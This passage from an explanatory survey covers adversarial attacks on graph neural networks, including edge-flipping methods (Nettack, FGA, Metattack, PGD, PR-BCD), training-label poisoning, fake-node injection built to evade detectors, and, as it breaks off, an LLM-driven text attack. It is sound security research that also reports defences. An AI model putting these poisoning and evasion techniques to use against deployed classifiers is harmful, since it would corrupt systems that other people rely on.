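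After a direct attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with 100 or more. Zügner and colleagues conclude that high-degree nodes are slightly harder to attack, but the budget grew with the degree, so a node with 100 links could receive 102 changes. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives a better idea of the difference because it allowed at most 20 changes for any target. On PolBlogs, Nettack succeeded against a GCN for 83% of randomly chosen nodes but only 10% of the 40 best-connected ones.

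Nettack also works with partial knowledge. Zügner and colleagues gave it only the part of the Cora graph closest to the target and trained the surrogate on that part. They then applied the chosen changes to the full graph and trained a GCN on it. With 10% of the graph visible, direct attacks still did significant damage, though they needed more changes than with full knowledge. Influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph. The direct-attack result fits the voting account, since a few hundred nearby papers are likely to include some poorly connected ones from another class.

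### Why gradients mislead on yes/no edges

Instead of trying every flip, an attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. One backward pass gives a gradient for every pair of nodes. A positive gradient suggests that adding the edge would raise the loss, and a negative one suggests that deleting it would. But a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and an edge can only be present or absent.

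We can see the error in the chain by increasing the strength t of a new edge from 0 to 1 and using the slope of the loss at t = 0 to predict the loss at t = 1. For a – d, the predicted loss is +1.57 and the true loss is +0.33. For a – c, the predicted loss is +0.55, which would flip the target, but the true loss is −0.04, so the target stays correctly classified. The normalisation causes much of the gap. An edge of strength t between a and d has weight t/(2 + t) in Â, which at first grows at a rate of 1/2 but reaches only 1/3 at t = 1.

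The gradient can even have the wrong sign. If c scores 0 and d scores −1 in the same chain, the slope for a – d is +0.02, yet adding the edge lowers the loss by 0.02. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in the loss, the gradients often approximated those changes poorly, and in two of the plots the signs disagreed. In their main experiment, the gradient baseline came close to Nettack against the GCN on Cora-ML but did much worse on PolBlogs, where it left 41% of targets correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack.

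Gradient attacks can recover much of this loss by taking one step at a time. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) of Chen and colleagues trains an ordinary GCN with ReLU and differentiates the target's cross-entropy with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. Because the graph is undirected, it averages the gradients for (i, j) and (j, i), then flips the pair with the largest absolute average. It skips pairs where the flip would go against the gradient, such as an existing edge with a positive gradient. After each flip, it recomputes the gradients on the new graph, so an error in one step does not carry over unchanged into the next.

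Chen and colleagues attacked 20 random nodes per class and retrained the GCN on each altered graph. The table shows the success rate with up to 20 changes and, in brackets, the average number of links changed, counting each failure as 20.

| Attack on a GCN | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, any pair of nodes | 100% (2.5) | 100% (3.5) | 87.9% (8.4) |
| FGA, direct | 100% (3.2) | 100% (3.9) | 85.7% (8.8) |
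| FGA, indirect | 88.3% (6.8) | 91.4% (7.7) | 25.5% (17.6) |
| Nettack | 92.9% (6.1) | 87.5% (6.9) | 83.0% (11.9) |

The gradient method FGA can match or beat Nettack, at least in its developers' own test. FGA also did not have to satisfy a degree test, and it ran considerably faster on Cora. In a more recent comparison, Ngo and colleagues allowed one change per target against tuned GCNs on Cora and Citeseer, and Nettack was only a few points ahead of FGA. Knowing the exact effect of each flip on the surrogate evidently matters less than it first seems, since the surrogate only approximates the network under attack.

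FGA's weakness is its memory use, because it needs a gradient value for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge. At four bytes per value, the full matrix takes about 1.5 gigabytes for PubMed and would take more than 200 gigabytes for a graph with 233,000 nodes.

### Learning from the classifier's answers

Nettack and FGA both train a substitute model, and this training requires labels and features. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces RL-S2V, which needs no substitute model. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and receives only the class that the attacked model predicts.

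The program changes a fixed number of edges, one at a time, then receives a reward of +1 if the model now misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not. It chooses each change using a Q-function, a learned estimate of the final reward for each possible move. In a graph of N nodes, choosing an edge directly would mean comparing about N² pairs, so the program picks one endpoint and then picks the other given the first, which means scoring about 2N options. A small graph network computes the Q-values from the nodes' features and surroundings. The program uses the same Q-function for all targets, so the attacker can apply it to new nodes without querying the classifier about them.

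In the node classification test, the attacker could delete only one edge within two hops of the target, and the GCN's weights stayed fixed. There were few enough of these edges to try each one, which gives the strongest possible attack under this rule. The table shows the GCN's accuracy. Finance is a graph of one day's transactions at an online retailer, with 2.4 million nodes.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
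|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| RL-S2V | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Every deletion tried | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

RL-S2V came within a percentage point of the optimal attack with very little information. It did less well on a second set of targets, which it attacked without any queries. There it reduced accuracy on Cora from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the largest possible drop. Random deletion reduced accuracy to 78.4%, and the best possible deletions would have reduced it to 70.8%.

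It is hard to judge from these results how well the method handles a large search. Deletions are weaker than insertions, and there are so few candidates that an attacker who can query the model could try each one. The split into two choices would help when inserting edges, where there are far more candidate pairs, but Dai and colleagues did not test insertions for node classification.

### Searching a small part of the graph

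Nettack's running time grows with the number of nodes because it scores a link to every one of them. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, point out that most of this work is unnecessary. Their Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack but keeps only a small subgraph around the target:

1. It extracts the target's two-hop neighbourhood.
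2. It finds the target's second most likely class and considers only nodes of that class as new neighbours.
3. From these it keeps as many as the budget allows changes, choosing the ones with the largest gradients.
4. It flips the edge with the strongest gradient in this enlarged subgraph, adds any nodes that the new edge has brought within two hops, and repeats.

SGA also divides the logits by 5 before applying softmax. Without this, a confident surrogate gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that rounding can reduce the gradient to zero. Nettack avoids the problem by working with the logits directly.

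Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 targets per graph, with a budget equal to each target's degree, and retrained the models afterwards. On PubMed, a direct attack with SGA took 0.02 seconds per target, compared with 39.5 for Nettack, and an influencer attack took 0.021 seconds, compared with 120.8. In the direct attack, memory for the graph fell from 769 kilobytes to 4. On Reddit, a graph of posts with 233,000 nodes and 11.7 million edges, SGA took about 12 seconds per target. Nettack was too slow to run on it, and a gradient attack over all pairs ran out of memory.

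SGA's smaller search was about as effective as Nettack's. Its direct attacks left the GCN with 2.1% accuracy on Cora's targets, compared with 2.4% after Nettack, and 2.0% on PubMed's, compared with 3.4%. On Reddit, SGA reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 5.4%, so having about a hundred genuine links gives a target little protection when the attacker may add another hundred. Influencer attacks only lowered it to 83.6%.

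This is a little surprising, because SGA takes new neighbours only from the target's second most likely class, and most of the noisiest false neighbours that Fang and colleagues found on Cora came from other classes. Evidently many edges can flip the target, so an attacker does not need the best one.

SGA does not test whether its changes are noticeable. Li and colleagues measured how much each attack changed degree assortativity, the correlation between the degrees of linked nodes. In direct attacks on PubMed, Nettack changed it by 0.13% on average, SGA by 0.18% and the all-pairs gradient attack by 0.42%. Nettack's degree test therefore has some effect, but SGA's changes are almost as hard to spot by this measure. Like Nettack's test, degree assortativity describes the whole graph and gives little information about the one node that gained the links.

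Other work narrows the search by looking at which nodes attacks tend to involve. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the journal version of the Nettack paper, reports patterns in the changes Nettack makes and presents them as a first step towards detecting attacks. GOttack, by Alom and colleagues, uses such a pattern to attack faster.

GOttack describes each node by its position in small connected patterns of up to five nodes. These 30 patterns contain 73 distinct positions, called orbits. For example, the end of a five-node path is one orbit and its middle is another. The method counts how often each node occupies each orbit and keeps only the nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, both of which lie at the tips of chain-like patterns. These make up about 23% of the nodes. GOttack then picks the edge flip involving one of these nodes that gives the highest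 surrogate loss, using Nettack's linear model and fast update. The counting happens once per graph and takes 0.17 seconds on Cora.

To justify the shortcut, Alom and colleagues counted how often Nettack itself chose such nodes for its first change:

| Graph | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% |
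| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The preference is strong on the first three graphs and almost absent on PubMed. On BlogCatalog, a blog network in which most links join nodes of different classes, Nettack chose these nodes no more often than expected by chance. These counts support the paper's claim that its strategy is universal only for some graphs.

The time savings vary just as much. Including all preparation, GOttack took 48 seconds on Cora against 60 for Nettack, and 512 against 917 on BlogCatalog. On PubMed both took about 245 seconds, while SGA took 68. GOttack leaves out three quarters of the candidates, but this cannot speed up other parts of the attack, such as training the surrogate. SGA's local subgraph removes far more work. GOttack and SGA were about equally strong, causing misclassification in 58% and 57% of cases, averaged over all budgets and datasets.

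## How can an attacker lower accuracy across the whole graph?

An attacker could run a targeted attack on one random node after another until they reach the limit on changes to the graph. Zügner and Günnemann tried this on Citeseer, using Nettack to choose one edge change for each random target. After they had changed 5% of the edges, a retrained GCN misclassified 31.9% of the unlabelled nodes, up from 28.5%. On two denser graphs, the procedure did not finish within three days.

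An attacker who picks target nodes at random wastes much of a shared budget. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 changes for about 2,500 unlabelled nodes. Changing one edge is enough to make the network misclassify some nodes, while others need a dozen changes, and the network already misclassifies some before the attack begins. A global attack has to find the nodes that need few changes without knowing the true labels. One change can also cause errors at several nodes, and in a poisoning attack it can affect distant nodes by changing the weights that the network learns.

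### Differentiating through the training run

Zügner and Günnemann's attack, Metattack, uses this last effect. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting that people normally tune to improve training, and adjusts it to lower the trained model's accuracy.

A false edge added before training can change the score of a node it doesn't touch, as a network with a single weight w shows. Suppose w starts at 0 and the only labelled node has feature +1 and a target score of 1. The attacker links this node to one with feature −1. If the link has strength a and the layer takes a plain mean, the labelled node's averaged feature is h = (1 − a)/(1 + a). One step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(wh − 1)², with a step size of 1, gives w = h. An isolated test node with feature +1 then gets the score w, which is 1 without the false edge (a = 0) and 0 with a false edge of strength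 a = 1.

With fixed weights, the edge has no effect on the test node, so the gradient for the edge is zero. Differentiating through the training step instead gives dw/da = −2 at a = 0, which correctly shows that the edge is harmful. As in the chain example, the slope overstates the effect of a whole edge.

For a real network, let θ_t be the weights after t training steps and α the step size. The gradient of the attacker's loss, called the meta-gradient, has a direct part and a part that runs through the weights:

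dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

dθ_(t+1)/dA = dθ_t/dA − α · d/dA [∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A)]

The second line traces the effect of the graph on the weights back through every step. The attack then proceeds greedily:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start from fresh random weights and train for 100 steps on the current graph.
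3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the predicted classes as labels, and differentiate it through all 100 steps with respect to every entry of A.
4. Reverse the sign of the gradient for existing edges, flip the allowed pair with the highest value, and return to step 2.

The surrogate is Nettack's linear two-layer GCN with the softmax put back. Metattack also keeps Nettack's degree test and never removes a node's last edge. The version above is called Meta-Self. Another, Meta-Train, maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, whose classes the attacker knows. A network can fit its training labels well and still do badly on other nodes, so the training loss is an imperfect guide.

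Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes, changed 5% of the edges and retrained the GCN. The table shows the share of unlabelled nodes it misclassified. DICE is a baseline that randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes, using the true labels of all nodes. "Fixed weights" is the attack with a gradient that treats the trained weights as constant when the graph changes.

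| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Fixed weights | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

Almost all of the damage comes from the part of the gradient that runs through training. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self adds about 200 errors by changing 399 edges, or one error for every two changes. Changing 1% of the edges barely raised the error rate, to 17.0%, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. Not knowing the test labels only slightly weakens the attack. A version that used the true labels ranked only a little higher on average and did worse than Meta-Self against the GCN on Cora-ML.

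On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann compared the networks with logistic regression on the papers' words, which ignores citations. The GCN and the Column Network beat this baseline on the clean graph, but both did worse than it after the attack changed 5% of the edges. DeepWalk was hurt most on PolBlogs, where its error rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than guessing between the two classes.

Another experiment confirms that Metattack works by corrupting the weights a GCN learns in training. With 25% of Cora-ML's edges changed, a GCN trained on the clean graph still classified 83% of nodes correctly on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean graph. A GCN trained on the altered graph classified about half or less of the nodes correctly on either graph. An operator who trains on a trusted copy of the graph and then applies the network to the altered one would therefore lose little accuracy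 to this particular attack.

It is less clear which edges damage the weights. About 81% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML were insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes, but DICE also adds such edges and lowers accuracy far less. Zügner and Günnemann compared the new edges with the original ones by path length, centrality and node degree, and found only a slight tendency for the new edges to join distant nodes with few links. They did not determine why these edges lower accuracy so much.

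The method also needs the whole history of the weights and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so a single graphics card limits it to roughly 20,000 nodes. A less demanding version adds up the gradients from each training step without differentiating through the steps. On PubMed it raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, slightly above the 15.3% error under DICE.

### Giving every possible edge a weight

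Metattack chooses one edge change at a time and does not revisit earlier choices. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adjust all the candidate changes together. They give each pair of nodes a weight s between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair unchanged and 1 adds the edge if it is missing or removes it if it exists. Values in between make part of that change. The weights must add up to no more than the budget.

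This relaxed problem is continuous, so an attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the weights along the gradient of the attack loss, then projects them to the nearest allowed point. The projection clips the weights to [0, 1]. If their total would exceed the budget, it first subtracts the same amount μ from every weight, with μ chosen so that the clipped weights sum to the budget.

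For example, suppose the budget is two changes and a gradient step produces the weights 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 gives a total of 2.6, which exceeds the budget. Subtracting μ = 0.25 before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2.

At the end, the attack uses the weights as probabilities to draw 20 random graphs. In the example, it would always flip the first pair, the second 65% of the time and the third 35% of the time. It discards graphs that exceed the budget and keeps the remaining graph that does the most damage.

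Xu and colleagues also built a min-max attack, which alternates attack steps with training steps, for a network that retrains. They tested both attacks on Cora and Citeseer with 5% of the edges changed. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate. "Greedy" is Metattack without retraining, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and CW is the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is based on the margin.

| Attack | Cora, fixed model | Citeseer, fixed model | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
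|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% | | |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% | | |
| Metattack | 22.7% | 31.2% | 29.6% | 39.7% |
| PGD, CE | 28.0% | 36.0% | | |
| PGD, CW | 27.8% | 37.1% | | |
| Min-max, CE | 26.4% | 34.1% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| Min-max, CW | 26.0% | 34.7% | 30.5% | 39.6% |

PGD lowers accuracy the most on a fixed model, where Metattack is weak for the reason just given. On retrained models, the min-max attack and Metattack perform about equally well. Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison is not quite fair, because the retraining inside their attack may stop at poor weights, which would itself lower accuracy. Later attacks combine Metattack's differentiation through training with PGD's updates to relaxed edge weights. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* does this with Meta-PGD, and *Poisoning × Evasion* does it with the more scalable method described below.

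### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

PGD and Metattack both sum a loss over many nodes, and cross-entropy is a poor choice for that loss. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks in which the loss rose steadily while accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its original level.

The cause is that cross-entropy has its largest gradients at nodes the network already gets badly wrong, and pushing those further does not lower accuracy. The gradient's size with respect to the correct class's logit is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of that class. The table gives this size in a two-class problem for four nodes and four losses.

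| Node | p | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Just wrong | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Just right | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Clearly right | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss gives no weight to nodes that are already misclassified, but it weights all correctly classified nodes equally, so an attack can use up its budget on confident nodes without changing any of their predicted classes. Masked cross-entropy averages over correctly classified nodes only and gives more weight to those near the decision boundary. On PubMed, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy in a greedy attack that flips the edge with the largest gradient at each step.

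With PGD, however, masked cross-entropy hardly helped. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient becomes zero, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from the weights of the edges that caused the misclassification. The weights shrink until the node returns to its correct class, and the cycle repeats. Geisler and colleagues therefore propose the tanh margin, the hyperbolic tangent of the best wrong logit minus the correct one. Its gradient remains large for nodes that are only just misclassified, which moves them a safe distance past the boundary, and is close to zero for nodes far from the boundary on either side. Gosch and colleagues later adopted it for their attacks.

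Metattack used cross-entropy, so its error rates may understate how much damage changing the same number of edges can do. The loss can matter as much as the search method, and a weak loss can make a network look robust when it is not.

### Searching a random block of edges

PGD has the same memory problem as FGA because it needs a weight for every pair of nodes. These weights would take 115 gigabytes for ogbn-arxiv and 24 terabytes for Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes. Most of them end up at zero because the budget allows only a few changes.

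Geisler and colleagues' Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD) keeps only a random block of b node pairs in memory. At each step it updates the weights in the block as PGD does and projects them back to the budget. It then keeps the pairs whose weights are above zero and replaces the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block would be kept, it drops the pairs with the lowest weights so that half can be replaced. After a set number of steps the attack stops replacing pairs, refines the remaining weights and samples a graph from them.

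Apart from what the network itself needs, memory grows with the block size b. The block must be larger than the budget, but it need not grow with the square of the number of nodes. For ogbn-arxiv, which has about 14 billion pairs, Gosch and colleagues use a block of 3 million, which takes up about 60 megabytes at 20 bytes per pair. Their 400 steps cover at most about 8% of all pairs. This is enough because many different edges can do similar damage, as the success of SGA's narrow search suggested. Block size still matters on large graphs, though more steps can make up for a smaller block.

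On Cora-ML, with changes equal to 10% of the edges, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while full PGD reduced it to 66.2%. On ogbn-arxiv, training and attacking the network took less than two minutes in total. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges, more than a million, pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a network that ignores the graph. Changing that many edges is more a worst case than a plausible attack. These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the true labels and all the edges.

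PR-BCD still performs well. In the 2026 one-change test by Ngo and colleagues, it flipped 32.1% of targets on Cora and 34.5% on Citeseer when the model stayed fixed, more than Nettack (29.6% and 28.1%) or PGD (29.3% and 25.5%). After retraining, Nettack did slightly better than PR-BCD on both graphs. LR-BCD, a variant by Gosch and colleagues, adds a local budget.

### Flipping training labels

An attacker who cannot change the edges may still be able to corrupt the training labels, for example when volunteers supply them. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, tried every possible label flip on a very small version of Cora-ML. The worst single flip reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81% to 64%. Few nodes are labeled in this task, so each label has a large influence.

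On larger graphs the attacker again faces a bilevel problem. One of Lingam and colleagues' solutions replaces the GCN with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, on the averaged features Â²X. The trained model then has a closed form, and the scores of the test nodes are

Ŷ = K H, where K = X̂_u (X̂_lᵀ X̂_l + λI)⁻¹ X̂_lᵀ

Here X̂_l and X̂_u hold the averaged features of the labelled and test nodes, λ sets the penalty, and H holds the training labels, with a 1 in the column of each node's class. Flipping training labels does not change K, so each test node's scores are a weighted sum of the training labels with fixed weights.

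The attacker can therefore compute each flip's effect separately. For a labelled node i and a class c, let G(i, c) be the sum of K(u, i) over the test nodes u whose true class is c. Changing node i's label from y to c lowers the total score of the test nodes' true classes by G(i, y) − G(i, c). For example, if the two values are 12 and −3, the flip lowers the total by 15. The attacker makes the flips with the largest reductions. Other versions of the attack use a kernel that describes an infinitely wide GCN, or differentiate through training as Metattack does.

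Restricting label flips to two classes often makes an attack stronger, even though it gives the attacker fewer options. Suppose a node depends on ten labels, six of which are wrong. The four correct labels are still the largest group if the wrong ones are spread over six classes, but not if all six belong to the same class. Lingam and colleagues prove a version of this for random flips.

Lingam and colleagues also found that earlier studies had overstated their attacks. Most of these studies used equal numbers of labels per class and left the GCN's settings untuned, which favoured the attacker. The studies also kept a large set of clean labels for validation, which favoured the defender. When Lingam and colleagues corrected the set-up on Cora-ML, with 7 to 42 flipped labels, the strongest previous attack was about 9 percentage points weaker on average. The attack in Liu, Huang and Yi's *Adversarial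 Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* did no better than random flips when 5% or 15% of labels were flipped. The new attacks were up to 8 points stronger than the previous best.

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) tests a defence called CoLAT against two of these attacks: NTK, which uses the kernel and flips labels between two classes, and SMulti, which can flip a label to any class. CoLAT trains a second network, the detector, to give linked nodes similar vectors if their labels agree and different vectors if they disagree. A labelled node gets a high score if its vector fits badly with its neighbours' vectors. In each round, CoLAT changes the labels of the highest-scoring nodes to whichever class gives the classifier the largest loss, then continues training on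 the changed labels.

The table shows test accuracy with 10% and 30% of the training labels flipped.

| Graph | Training | No attack | NTK, 10% | NTK, 30% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Plain GCN | 82.7% | 64.7% | 46.3% | 66.7% | 35.6% |
| | CoLAT | 83.8% | 77.7% | 53.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| Citeseer | Plain GCN | 74.1% | 67.2% | 33.2% | 67.4% | 41.0% |
| | CoLAT | 74.2% | 72.9% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 59.4% |
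| PubMed | Plain GCN | 79.4% | 69.4% | 35.2% | 74.3% | 49.9% |
| | CoLAT | 81.7% | 77.1% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 71.1% |

On Cora-ML, using NTK to flip 10% of the labels, only 28, lowers the plain GCN's accuracy by 18 points. Metattack needed to change 399 edges to lower it by 8. The experiments use different splits, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an attacker gains far more from access to labels than from access to the same number of edges.

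Bissessur and colleagues attribute part of CoLAT's gain to repairing labels, but their own counts make this doubtful. In one SMulti run, CoLAT restored 10 of 28 false labels, gave 7 others a different wrong class, and flipped 13 correct labels. That left 31 wrong labels, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. The gain more likely comes from breaking up the attacker's chosen combination of errors and from training on labels that keep changing. When they used the detector to correct labels only once, before training, the gain under SMulti at 20% fell from about 26 points to 8.

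The attacks in these tests were not adaptive, so an attacker who knows about the detector might do better. CoLAT also gives no guarantee, unlike the certificates in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026). CoLAT depends on homophily, since the detector expects neighbours to share labels. On Actor, a heterophilic graph where a plain GCN reaches 29% accuracy without an attack, CoLAT raised accuracy under SMulti at 30% from 10.8% to 14.4%.

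## What can an attacker do with new nodes or rewritten text?

Most of the attacks described so far change the links of existing nodes, which on a social network would mean logging in to other people's accounts. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, consider that almost impossible and inject fake accounts instead. Citation graphs are open to the same attack, since anyone can post a paper that cites someone else's, which gives the cited paper a new neighbour without its authors' consent. On some networks, though, a user has to accept a friend request before a new account can link to them.

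### Building the fake nodes

In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and links. The budget usually limits how many nodes the attacker can add and how many links each can have, and restricts their features to the range found in the graph.

The voting example shows what the attacker gains. The target scores +1, as do its two neighbours of normalised degree 10, and a link to an existing paper that scores −1 leaves the target at 0.28. A fake paper whose only link goes to the target has a normalised degree of 2, so its vote weighs more. The attacker can also fill it with the words that count most against the target's class. If these give it a score of −2, the result is

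1/4 + 2/√(4·10) − 2/√(4·2) = 0.25 + 0.32 − 0.71 = −0.14

and one fake node flips the target.

Wang and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on GCNs. The attack starts with fake nodes that have no features and no links to real nodes. At each step, it computes the gradient of the targets' summed margins with respect to every possible link and feature of the fake nodes, then adds the link and the feature that the gradient predicts will do the most damage. Because links and features are yes/no entries, these predictions are subject to the errors described for FGA.

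On Cora, they attacked 100 random nodes at once with about 68 fake nodes (2.5% of the graph), each with ten links on average. The GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 81% to 3%, compared with 79% when the fake nodes had random features and links. On Citeseer, the attack lowered accuracy from 73% to 4%. This budget is generous because, if all the links went to the targets, each target gained about seven, while the average Cora paper has four. Against a single target, three fake nodes with about five links each lowered the GCN's accuracy to 8% on Cora and 9% on Citeseer.

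Well-connected nodes were harder to attack, as the voting account predicts. In one Citeseer run, the GCN still correctly classified 4% of targets with up to five links, half of those with 11 to 20, and all of those with more than 20.

The attack also worked after retraining, leaving the model with 4% accuracy on Cora and 8% on Citeseer. However, Wang and colleagues assigned labels to the fake nodes, and an attacker who only opens accounts might not control those labels.

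Fake nodes with strange features are easy to remove, so a second version of the attack trains a discriminator, a small network that separates fake nodes from real ones, and favors features that the discriminator misclassifies as real. On Cora, this cut a separate detector's F1 score (1 means perfect detection) from 0.67 to 0.47. The GCN's accuracy on the targets was 9% instead of 3%, so the attack was only slightly less effective.

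### More powerful than editing edges, and easier to spot

In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a linear GCN with fixed weights on a graph without isolated nodes, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack that edits existing edges and features. The injection attack needs no more new nodes than the other attack has edits.

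The proof replaces each added edge with a new node. Suppose an edge editor links target u to an existing node v. In one layer, with d again counting the self-loop, this adds X_v/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)) to u's vector. The injector instead creates a node w linked to both u and v. Its normalised degree is 3, so it adds X_w/√(3(d_u + 1)). The two are equal if

X_w = X_v · √(3/(d_v + 1))

Because v is not isolated, d_v is at least 2 and the factor is at most 1, so X_w stays within the allowed range. If v has ten links, the factor is 0.5, so the injector can use X_v without scaling it down and double the effect on the target. A similar choice of X_w works with more layers.

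The argument holds only if the attacker can scale the features, which is impossible when each feature records whether a paper contains a word. The new node also uses two links where the editor used one, so the comparison is biased towards injection if the attacker is limited by the number of links.

Freely chosen features also make the attack easier to detect. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that optimising a fake node's features by gradient steps never raises its cosine similarity to the target. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and negative for opposed ones. The fake node often ends up far less similar to the target than genuine neighbours are, which breaks homophily around the target. A defender can cut edges between dissimilar nodes, much as Wu and colleagues did using shared words. With this defence, and under further assumptions, including that features directly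 encode the class, injecting nodes does no more harm than editing edges.

The attacker can respond by adding a term to the objective that rewards each fake node for resembling its neighbours. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on nodes unseen in training, using a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. PGD here links fake nodes at random and optimises their features, while TDGIA uses a rule of thumb to pick vulnerable nodes to link to. The table gives the accuracy of the best network among those that cut or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes, and of the best among those that add layer normalisation and adversarial training.

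| Attack | Cora, similarity defences | Cora, strongest defences | ogbn-arxiv, similarity defences | ogbn-arxiv, strongest defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| PGD | 83.1% | 85.7% | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| PGD with similarity term | 52.6% | 78.0% | 55.4% | 68.7% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 85.7% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| TDGIA with similarity term | 57.0% | 79.5% | 49.4% | 63.6% |

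Injection barely affects the similarity defences on Cora unless the attack includes the extra term, which pushes their accuracy below the 61.8% of a network that ignores the graph. The term makes the attack somewhat weaker against undefended networks, so an attacker has to guess whether the network is defended. Some robustness certificates also cover injected nodes.

### One fake node, guided by the model's scores

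Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, describe an attacker that, unlike Chen, Yang and colleagues', doesn't train a surrogate. It doesn't know the network's design, weights or training data, but it sees the features and links around the target and can query the network for its prediction scores. Each query gives it more information than RL-S2V, the earlier reinforcement learning attack, which received only the predicted class. Lan and Yuan say the number of queries is limited but give no figure, so it is hard to judge how many the attack would need in practice.

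The TIRBA attack adds one fake node with one link to the target. Its reward is the increase in the network's loss, measured against the network's original prediction, so the attacker needs no true labels. To narrow the search, TIRBA steers the fake node's features towards the average features of the target's second most likely class.

Lan and Yuan report the share of nodes misclassified, including those the network already got wrong. The table shows the results for a GCN.

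| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random fake node | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

Assuming the attack corrected no wrong predictions, TIRBA flipped about 55% of the correctly classified nodes on Cora and 85% on PubMed. The study's highest misclassification rate, 94% for a graph attention network on PubMed, includes the 24% of nodes that were misclassified before the attack. Even a random fake node does great damage on PubMed, so results on that graph are weaker evidence of the search's quality.

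The paper presents the joint choice of features and links as its main advance, but these tests hardly examine it, because with a budget of one link the fake node always connects to the target and the attack only chooses features. *PEANUT* (2026) describes another black-box injection attack, which needs neither a surrogate nor reinforcement learning. It does need the vectors the network computes for the nodes, which a public service might not reveal.

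### When the features are text

In many graphs the nodes carry text, such as a paper's title or a product description, and a language model turns it into the feature vector. An attacker can then rewrite the text but can't set the vector directly, which makes injection harder. *Intruding with Words* (2024) used language models to write text for injected nodes, and the attack weakened as the text became more readable.

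Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, have a language model choose the edge changes as well as rewrite the text. Their attack, BadGraph, changes the graph after training and never queries the victim. For each target paper it works as follows:

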